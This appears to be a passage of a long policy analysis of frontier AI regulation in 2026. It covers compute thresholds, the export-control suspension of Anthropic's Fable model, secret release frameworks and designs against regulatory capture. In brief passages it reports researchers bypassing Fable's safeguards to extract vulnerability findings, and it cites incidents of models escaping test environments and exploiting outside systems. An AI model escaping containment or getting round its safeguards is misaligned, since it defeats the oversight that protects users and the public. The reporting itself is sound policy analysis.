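Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over two years as in the two years before. The change came in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures.

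Better algorithms matter most for a fixed threshold. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so that developers need a sixth as much compute for the same capability. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take this many after t years:

10^26 / 6^t

| Years later | Operations needed | Compared with the thresholds |
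|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | At the US states' threshold |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | Below the states', above the EU's |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | Below both |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | Less than a twentieth of the EU's |

At this rate, the compute needed for the capability drops below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. The rate is uncertain. In 2024, several of the same researchers estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. On that estimate, the capability would need about 4.4 × 10^24 operations after three years, ten times more than at the first rate but still below both thresholds. Efficiency may also improve at a different rate for dangerous skills such as hacking than for general ability.

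### What Kaplan's disclosure means for coverage

Legal commentators used to expect the opposite problem. An October 2025 analysis by the Carnegie Endowment noted that only a few models exceeded SB 53's compute threshold, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of "scope creep" as more models crossed it.

Fourteen months later, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so these models are below California's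 threshold.

The state laws still apply to Anthropic. Training one model with more than 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer, and the definition, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, has no expiry date. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, guesses that Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, took more than that. If so, Anthropic still has to maintain its safety framework, but it doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a smaller Claude model.

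The effect on a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations, from a developer with more than $500 million in revenue, would be as follows:

| Law | If the developer has also trained a model above 10^26 | If it has never done so |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The EU presumes systemic risk, and all four duties apply to the model | The same |
| California, New York and Illinois | The developer needs a framework, but no transparency report for this model | No duties |

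The second column matters more for the future. If efficiency keeps improving, a new company might build a model as capable as today's best without ever reaching 10^26, and none of the three state laws would cover that company, however much it earned. Neither would the FRONTIER Act, since all three of its tiers start from the same threshold.

The EU is better protected than California. Its compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that the European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute case by case, based on their capabilities. A recital in the AI Act counts the compute that developers use to generate synthetic training data. California's definition doesn't mention generating data, so if a developer used a huge model to write training material for a small one, it is unclear whether that compute would count.

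Kaplan's disclosure also reveals an enforcement problem. The laws depend on the amount of training compute, which only the developer knows for certain, and outsiders' estimates of Claude's had been wrong.

### Sacks's complaint about 10^25

The states' threshold may be too high, but David Sacks complained that a proposed federal one was too low. In October 2026, Anthropic was circulating a draft safety bill in Congress, and *Politico* published a leaked copy. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle, reports that the bill would have let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

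Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, responded the next day in an X post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces in part. Sacks allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that the threshold is 100 times too low because leading models take about 10²⁷ operations, and that the costs would give richer laboratories an advantage over smaller ones.

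Kaplan's statement came four days later and weakens the comparison. If most of the year's Claude models were below 10^26, they were less than ten times above 10^25, and a threshold at 10^26 would have left out most of Anthropic's own releases. Anthropic presumably knew this when it chose 10^25, which would cover its own models as well as its smaller rivals', so it is hard to see the choice as simply an attempt to burden competitors.

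Sacks's point is stronger when applied to the future. Under the chip prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, the same run would cost about $5 million in three years, and many start-ups could afford it. How much the bill would hurt them depends on the duties it imposes and whether it also has a revenue or spending test. California's law covers only developers that used enough compute themselves, so it excludes a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's large model. A federal bill without such a clause could cover many more companies.

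Sacks and the people who want a lower threshold are describing two effects of the same fall in costs. In three years, on these assumptions, 10^25 operations would cost $5 million. A capability that takes 10^26 operations and $140 million today would cost only about $220,000, because algorithms would have improved as well as chips. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more small companies and miss a larger number of dangerous models. Raising it would exempt some of those companies but miss even more of the dangerous models.

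### Who can change the thresholds

| Rule | Who can change the compute threshold | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Secretary of Commerce | The proposed rule kept 10^26; Trump revoked the order |
| SB 1047 | A state agency, by yearly regulation | Newsom vetoed the bill |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations | No change; first recommendations due by January 1, 2027 |
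| EU AI Act | European Commission, by delegated act | Still 10^25 |
| FRONTIER Act | A federal official, upwards only | Still a bill |

A delegated act lets the Commission adjust details of an EU law without passing a new one. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to use this power to change the threshold. The Commission has had the authority and an obvious reason to change the threshold but has not done so, which shows that the power to update a rule doesn't guarantee updates. However, the Commission may have reviewed the threshold and still thought it was right, which would be easier to defend for 10^25 than for 10^26.

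California's Department of Technology can only advise, but Future of Privacy Forum sees even this advisory role as a source of flexibility. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, SB 53's value will depend partly on whether the state keeps updating its definition of the frontier. Public comments for the department's first report were due before June 1, 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure. The department may still consider the new information, since the law requires it to assess recent developments.

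The law also tells the department what to consider, and some of the instructions conflict. The department should prefer definitions that are simple, that let developers know early whether they are covered, and that outsiders can check. A compute threshold is simple and lets developers know early, but it is hard for outsiders to check. The department must also align California's definition with any federal one, as far as this fits the law's purposes. California took its threshold of 10^26 from a federal order. If Congress took that number from California and passed it in the FRONTIER Act, it would become the federal standard that the department has to consider.

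The FRONTIER Act's power to raise the threshold but not lower it would be the most rigid of these arrangements, since Kaplan's figures suggest that the threshold may need to come down.

### Rules that did change

There is also good evidence against lock-in. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The EU postponed its duties on high-risk uses of AI by 16 months for stand-alone systems, only about eight months after the Commission proposed the delay. Colorado delayed its AI law, and New York rewrote much of its own before it took effect. Congress even abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, though it took four decades to do so.

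Most of these rules were still easy to change. One president can revoke another's order without a vote. The European, Colorado and New York rules hadn't started to apply, so fewer companies had paid to comply and fewer officials had built routines around them. In the EU, the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. By contrast, the EU's duties on general-purpose models already applied, and they seem to have survived unchanged. This is what we would expect from path dependence, although the EU's high-risk duties also affected far more businesses and so had more opponents.

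California offers the best test of whether lawmakers will change a frontier AI law that companies already follow. On November 18, 2026, less than 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for a much stricter system. The state would set baseline standards, whereas SB 53 lets each company write its own framework. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

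The legislature may reject these recommendations, but they are evidence against the fear that a weak first law makes a stronger one impossible. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) raised that fear about Anthropic's draft, arguing that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could prevent stronger rules later. Anthropic agreed to revise the draft after similar criticism from safety advocates, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

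SB 53 seems to have left room for further regulation. Ziosi and colleagues describe it as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and the governor's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited flaws in outside systems as a reason to go further. A weak federal law could make later change harder if it stopped the states from acting, because stronger rules could no longer start there.

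## Informal government control over a few developers

Officials can also control a handful of companies without passing a law. They can ask a company for something and let it guess what would happen if it refused. This is the reverse of the capture Stigler described, because the government steers the industry.

Writing a general rule takes roughly the same work whether it covers five firms or 5,000, while separate negotiations take more work with every firm. If a rule takes F hours of staff time and dealing with one firm takes k hours, negotiating with n firms is less work as long as

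nk < F

Suppose that officials need 20,000 hours of work to draft a rule, read comments on it and defend it in court, and 500 hours to negotiate with one developer. Negotiating with five frontier developers would then take 2,500 hours, and negotiation would take less work than a rule for up to 39 firms. Negotiation also finishes sooner and leaves less for courts and outsiders to examine.

### From Mythos to the export controls

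In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations, for defensive work. The White House had no procedure for such a model. It nevertheless opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access, according to a Wall Street Journal report from the same month cited in a letter from the Office of Representative Latta.

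The administration was already preparing an executive order by May. Trump rejected one draft, which gave the government 90 days to review a model, out of concern for innovation. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites reports that David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, helped bring about the rejection and dropped his opposition once the review period was cut to 30 days.

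On June 2, Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "trusted partners", and can help the government choose those partners. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order never defines a trusted partner or limits how long the partners may have the model before everyone else. Public release could therefore come well after the 30 days, which some news reports wrongly described as a countdown to it.

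The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A later clause leaves the agencies' existing legal powers unchanged.

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Three days later the Commerce Department told the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

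The directive followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. The report seems not to have been the only reason. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had already asked Anthropic, unsuccessfully, to hold back the models. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks.

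The government let some US organisations have Mythos 5 back on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed an export licence because it had agreed to several conditions, including working with the government on protocols for future releases.

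### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on June 26 by opening the model to only about 20 companies. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news", and the company wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On July 8 the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

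The administration met the August 1 deadline for finishing the voluntary framework that the June order called for. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had sent edits to a draft in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026), though a White House official said "many more" companies were involved. On August 4, White House staff went over the finished text with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants would get the details and that the June order doesn't require publication.

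Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) announced a lawsuit on September 1 to obtain the text of those rules. A week later, more than two dozen groups from the left and the right also asked for it. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government responded on October 30 by withholding all 30 records it had found, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before. It mainly cited national security and the confidentiality of business information.

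The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small news site, describes three kinds of document:

- the framework, seven pages long and dated July 31
- a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority
- 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model

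The messages date from June 25 to September 17, so officials began clearing partners five weeks before the framework was finished. On GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, while Axios reported that the government had approved the partners. The word "cleared" in the messages suggests that Axios was right.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of early November. The framework apparently remained secret in early December.

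### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that companies now need the government's approval to release a model, although no law requires a licence. He sees the government's treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. They could also delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

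Conner presents these cases as hypothetical, but the administration had already been in a dispute with Anthropic. In February the Department of Defense labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not drop contract terms limiting the use of its models in mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center.

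The administration argues that the danger was real and urgent. A model that can break into banks and hospitals may do its damage long before an agency could finish a rule. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), from five Democratic senators, makes a similar concession but warns that even justified interventions can do wider harm. The restriction on OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with the government, is also better explained by a general fear of hacking than by a wish to punish Anthropic.

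Anthropic disputes the technical grounds for the directive. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. In Anthropic's later tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the only exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic has a lot at stake in these results, and the government has published nothing to compare them with.

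Conner also calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the June 2 order. Legally, this is an overstatement, because the order says only that its own section creates no licensing power, and the Commerce Department used a different power. But a developer who read the order on June 2 could hardly have expected the controls that followed ten days later.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who co-wrote the paper on entity-based regulation, had predicted that the order would lead to involuntary licensing. His main complaint, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), is that nobody knows the requirements, including the administration. Officials have had a written framework since the end of July, so the administration probably knows the requirements now, but developers outside the briefings still don't. Hightechir's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for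 Frontier AI* observes that, because the test is classified, a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by going to the government.

Nearly all of these critics want the government to have some power. Transformer accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this system the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the release. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute. Conner wants Congress to give the president temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review.

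The public record contains only two clear cases. Anthropic released Fable without approval and lost it for 18 days, while OpenAI waited for approval. If later developers have also waited, "licensing" is the right word, but the government is withholding the records that would show whether they did.

### Deference, favouritism and precedent

A developer that receives a request will compare the cost of agreeing, c, with the expected cost of refusing. If the government would retaliate with probability q and the retaliation would cost L, the developer agrees when

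c < qL

Suppose a limited launch would cost a developer $40 million and losing its best model for 18 days would cost $400 million. The developer should agree to officials' request for a limited launch if it sees more than a 10% chance of losing the model in retaliation for refusing. Before June 12, a developer might have put that chance close to zero. OpenAI had to answer such a request less than two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline. In an industry this small, every company notices such an example, so officials rarely have to repeat it.

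This is consistent with what OpenAI did but doesn't prove its motive. OpenAI says it favours compulsory evaluations, so it might have agreed without any threat. Its consent also left little to challenge in court, because a company that grants a request has no order to appeal. Anthropic, by contrast, could challenge the Pentagon's label because the label was a formal decision.

It isn't always clear whom a company needs to satisfy. The June order gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role, yet Lutnick signed the letter that took Fable offline. Amazon had taken its concerns to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes a clash between Bessent and the national cyber director over who should lead. Companies therefore have good reason to stay on friendly terms with everybody.

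Informal control can lead to favouritism even if every official is honest. A bank that gets a model weeks early can find holes in its software before attackers do, an advantage that competitors without early access lack. The government says the names of trusted partners come from customer lists the developers submitted. This makes it less likely that officials pick their friends, but it favours organisations that already buy from the largest developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the August briefings mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. Nvidia, which supports open models, did take part.

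Amazon invests in Anthropic but also develops competing models, and its private report led to the removal of a rival product. Nothing suggests that Amazon meant to harm Anthropic, but there is no published standard for how serious a bypass must be to justify removal, so outsiders can't rule out that a competitor's complaint counted for more than it should have.

Large developers may not object to all of this informal control. Just Security argues that firms confident of their access can gain more from influencing officials' decisions than from a comprehensive law, and that the June order strengthens both the White House and the leading companies. On this view, informal control can turn into regulatory capture. The companies' public statements suggest otherwise, since Anthropic has asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, and OpenAI objected to the process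 it went through. But both companies also helped edit the framework, which others are not allowed to read.

Some of this informal control could outlast the current administration. A new president could revoke the order in a day, but would still have the classified test, the contacts with each company and the knowledge that an export directive can take a model offline within hours. Anthropic has also promised the government early access to its models, staff to work alongside the testers and a significant amount of computing power.

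The government may also use its informal control for more purposes. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* expects interventions to become more frequent and suggests that the government could also stop companies from fully automating AI development. Many people worried about AI would welcome that, but a president could use the same control to influence what models say about politics. Conner fears that this could become a secret condition of release.

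### Whether regulating few firms was the cause

The federal government had no frontier AI statute when it issued the June 2 order and the June 12 directive. The order cites only the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws of the United States, and the directive used export controls, which apply to companies of any size. California had a frontier AI law, SB 53, but it gives the state no power to hold back a model. Opponents of frontier AI laws could cite these events as a warning about where regulating a few companies leads, but the legal record doesn't support that.

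The timing doesn't support it either. SB 53 had been in force for three months when Mythos appeared, and the White House got involved because of the model's hacking ability. The events of June would almost certainly have happened without SB 53.

The small number of frontier developers is a better explanation, because it helps explain both the laws and the informal control. With so few developers, legislators can write a statute that leaves most businesses alone, and officials can settle matters in a few meetings. If 200 companies had offered models as capable as Fable, taking one offline would have protected nobody, and the government would have had to write a general rule or give up. Informal control would also fail against a model whose weights anyone can download. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* reports that the administration was considering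 extending the framework to open models, and this limit on informal control may be why.

The small number of firms was not enough by itself to produce this control. There were just as few in 2024, when the government relied on agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave federal testers access to major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes these agreements, which imposed no delay. By 2026, the models were more dangerous and the administration was willing to use export law in a new way.

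The lack of a federal statute may have contributed to this informal control. In June, Axios described Congress as "frozen" on AI, with the administration filling the gap through decisions about individual companies. A law with a defined procedure for dangerous models would have given officials an alternative to an order aimed at foreigners. But such a law could also strengthen informal pressure, because companies will take requests very seriously from a regulator that can suspend a model for 90 days, as the FRONTIER Act would allow.

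People can support either formal rules or informal control without supporting the other. Ball argued for statutes covering large developers in 2025 and attacked the informal system a year later. If Congress passes such a statute, the number of requests the government makes outside it would be the best evidence of whether formal rules replace informal control or add to it.

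## Rule designs meant to limit capture and lock-in

A statute for large AI developers can include safeguards against capture and lock-in, most of which have been tried in other industries. These safeguards often conflict with each other. For example, if officials can easily change a threshold, they can keep it up to date, but lobbyists then have a reason to press them about it at every review.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

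A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This counters lock-in because, to keep the law, lawmakers must vote again once they know how it has worked. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a sunset clause for frontier AI in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for a federal law. The whole regulatory system it sets out would end after nine years unless Congress reauthorised it, and the Government Accountability Office would review each part before then.

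Sunset clauses have a mixed record. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because gun-rights groups only had to prevent a vote. In 2002 Congress created a temporary federal backstop for terrorism insurance, and insurers and property owners have since persuaded it to extend the program at least four times. So sunset clauses tend to remove laws whose beneficiaries are poorly organised, whether or not the laws are bad. By Olson's reasoning, a safety law that protects everyone a little would be more likely to expire than one that protects a few incumbents.

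A narrower sunset can shift the need for a new vote onto the industry. In the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, as Roll Call reported, only the preemption of state laws had a time limit. If Congress had done nothing for three years, the states would have regained their power, so the industry would have needed a vote to keep the preemption.

Scheduled reviews are milder because the law stays in force while officials reconsider it. They cost little, but officials can hold a review and change nothing.

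### Triggers that officials can change

The law ARI proposes would at first cover developers that had trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would adjust the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

Each review also gives lobbyists another chance. If a campaign to weaken a threshold has a 20% chance of success at any one review, the chance that it succeeds at least once in five reviews is

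1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

The harm depends on whether a later official can reverse the change. Under the FRONTIER Act's upwards-only power, a company that won an exemption could keep it until Congress acted. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

ARI's safety standards would ratchet the other way: they could change, but never in a way that left the public with a smaller safety margin than before. This guards against capture that weakens the rules, but not against capture that raises barriers to entry. If an incumbent got its own expensive procedures into the standard, they could be very hard to remove. Letting officials move a threshold in both directions, as the European Commission can, seems safer than either ratchet if they publish their reasons each time.

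### An agency with its own experts

Callander, who described regulation as a race against a growing industry, wants legislators to delegate AI regulation to an independent agency before the industry becomes too powerful. Overturning an agency's authority usually takes 60 votes in the US Senate, which makes the agency harder to pressure than a single politician. Callander would prefer a new agency for AI alone. An easier alternative is to assign AI regulation to an existing agency early, so that companies can't "venue shop" among several agencies for the friendliest one. The 2026 rivalry between federal departments over frontier models shows how much opportunity companies have to do this.

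Callander suggests that finance might look different if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the misconduct of the 2000s. When Congress did create the bureau, it provided funding through the Federal Reserve so that legislators couldn't easily cut its budget. But that didn't protect the bureau from the White House. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president could dismiss its director at will, and in February 2025 an acting director ordered the staff to stop nearly all their work.

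An agency also needs people who understand the technology. Wei and colleagues recommend more money for government technical expertise and stricter limits on officials who leave for industry. One of their interviewees noted that government ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to spot conflicts of interest. But strict limits also discourage the engineers that an agency most needs to hire.

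*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) suggests starting with a national registry. Developers would confidentially tell the government how they trained and tested their most advanced models and what risks they know of, but they wouldn't have to meet any standard. The registry's staff would learn the technology from these filings and could later form the core of a regulator.

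ARI wants a full inspectorate from the start, with teams that supervise each developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve does at the largest banks. The Fed's experience makes this model worrying. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision, and he found in 2009 that examiners were too deferential to the banks. ARI would rotate its examiners to prevent this, but rotation would also take them away from the systems they had come to know.

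The FRONTIER Act would have an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security write the rules for safety frameworks and license outside verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's office in only one line of its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, so the office wouldn't be independent of the administration. The Commerce Department also exists to promote American business. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

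In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) call for a new agency with a wider remit that includes competition and data protection. They accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary but think such rules leave out the cloud, search and app markets that AI depends on. A wider remit might make capture harder, since the agency would deal with many companies whose interests differ. But the agency would take longer to set up, and more industries would have reason to oppose it.

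### A formal role for public-interest groups

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed another defence, tripartism, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They began with a dilemma. An agency and a company that deal with each other for years can both save money by cooperating, because the company fixes problems voluntarily and the agency avoids costly inspections and lawsuits. But long relationships and wide discretion also make capture easier. Tripartism tries to keep the cooperation by adding a public-interest group with three rights:

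- to see all the information the regulator has
- to take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company
- to sue or prosecute under the statute on the same terms as the regulator

A public interest group's right to sue matters most, because it means an agency that ignores a violation can no longer promise the company an escape from punishment. The company therefore gains less by winning the agency over. Companies might try to capture the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place.

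In a 1991 study, David Weil found that unionized US workplaces were more likely than non-union ones to receive safety inspections, and that they received more thorough inspections and higher penalties. Weil compared existing workplaces, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of this.

Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent of a union, because the whole public is at risk from a catastrophe. Sharing everything the regulator knows could also spread details of how a model helps with weapons or hacking. A group that sued over every disagreement would destroy the cooperation that tripartism is supposed to preserve.

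Existing laws mostly give civil society only a consulting role. The EU AI Act, as adopted, creates a forum that includes civil society but can only advise. California's SB 813, a September 2026 law on outside verifiers, has the state consult consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but need not include anyone from consumer, labour or civil society groups.

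State attorneys general could fill part of the gap. Under the June draft, they could have received all the non-public results of audits and verification, and would have shared enforcement with the federal attorney general, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). For the July bill, *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) mentions only a right to opt in to incident reports. Many enforcers are harder to capture than one, as Teachout argued, but few attorneys general have staff who could judge a technical claim about a model.

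### Limits on orders against a model

Published reasons and judicial review are remedies for informal state power, but the June 2026 directive against Anthropic had neither. The directive was difficult to contest because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies in court.

ARI would let senior officials halt the development or use of a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. To uphold it, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. The review wouldn't slow the government down in a real emergency, because the order would already be in force. Under such a law, the directive of June 12 would have lapsed on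 June 15 unless the government had taken its evidence to a judge.

Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted, the Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission must state its grounds and normally hear the provider first, and the provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

Judges may defer to officials on national security, especially if the evidence is secret. Judicial review also does not help when a company grants a request voluntarily, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. A statute could require officials to record every request to delay or limit a model and send the list to Congress, but a company hoping for favours would be unlikely to point out omissions.

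### Keeping the industry divided

Callander's other remedy is to let AI companies grow but stop them from turning their size into political power. Regulation could keep the businesses with the most money separate from those with many employees and a popular product. Legislators can also influence how the industry divides by choosing whether to regulate models or the apps built on them. Companies in a divided industry lobby against each other, which weakens their influence and reveals information they would otherwise keep from officials.

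The best precedent is probably the Glass–Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial from investment banking. The economist Luigi Zingales argued in 2012 that it had kept finance politically divided for decades, with banks, investment firms and insurers lobbying against one another. The separation ended once big firms wanted to combine. Citicorp merged with the insurer Travelers in 1998, even though the law would have forced the new company to sell much of its insurance business. Congress changed the law the next year.

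Separating AI companies in this way would be drastic, since one company, Google, designs chips, runs a cloud business, trains frontier models and sells apps. Preserving existing divisions within the industry is easier. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the technology lobby fought the Illinois audit law fiercely, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join in, and the law passed. A broad antitrust waiver would make these divisions harder to preserve.

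### Regulatory markets

Some proposals would hand much of the work to private regulators. Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed the idea of regulatory markets with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that such a market would regulate. It has five steps:

1. The government sets an outcome. For example, a model must not make it easier for terrorists to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do.
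2. It licenses several private regulators, which work out the tests and procedures needed to achieve that outcome.
3. Each developer must hire one of them and meet its requirements, but may switch to another.
4. A developer in good standing with its private regulator is in good standing with the government.
5. The government checks whether the private regulators achieve the outcome and can suspend or revoke their licences.

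Private regulators could raise capital and pay the salaries that AI engineers expect, so Hadfield thinks they would invent better tests than a government agency could. They would want to please their customers, but a regulator that failed to deliver the required outcome would lose its licence, and with it its whole business. Hadfield concludes that capture would probably be no more likely than with public regulators, and might be less likely.

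The argument depends on whether the government can measure the outcome. It can count accidents involving self-driving cars, but a good record is weak evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes. If strict regulation leaves a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe each year and lax regulation leaves 2%, the chance of five years without one is about 98% under the strict regulator and 90% under the lax one. After five such years, the government would have almost no basis for revoking the lax regulator's licence.

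Hadfield compares private regulators with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers under a federal agency's supervision. FINRA has no competitors, so it isn't evidence that a market of regulators would work. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a FINRA for AI in 2026. Altman and Musk praised the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because it is backed by nearly a century of securities law and a public agency that approves its rules. The United States has no such law or agency for AI.

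### Certification in return for liability protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary certification for developers, with protection from lawsuits as the incentive. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit each participating developer once a year. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits in tort (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) over customers' misuse of its models. The protection wouldn't apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the harm came from its own use of a model.

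The plan responds to Ball's fears that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and that, without reform, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would set the first standards in lawsuits against whichever company was richest. Ball also argues that the law doesn't hold telephone companies responsible for customers who commit fraud by phone. The comparison to AI developers is imperfect, because a developer can train its model to refuse a dangerous request, while a telephone company can do little about what people say.

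Ball's plan would substitute audits for some of the protection that lawsuits provide, so the public would gain only if the audits were good. ARI rejects this exchange, and under its blueprint passing an examination never protects a developer from liability.

### Shopping for a lenient certifier

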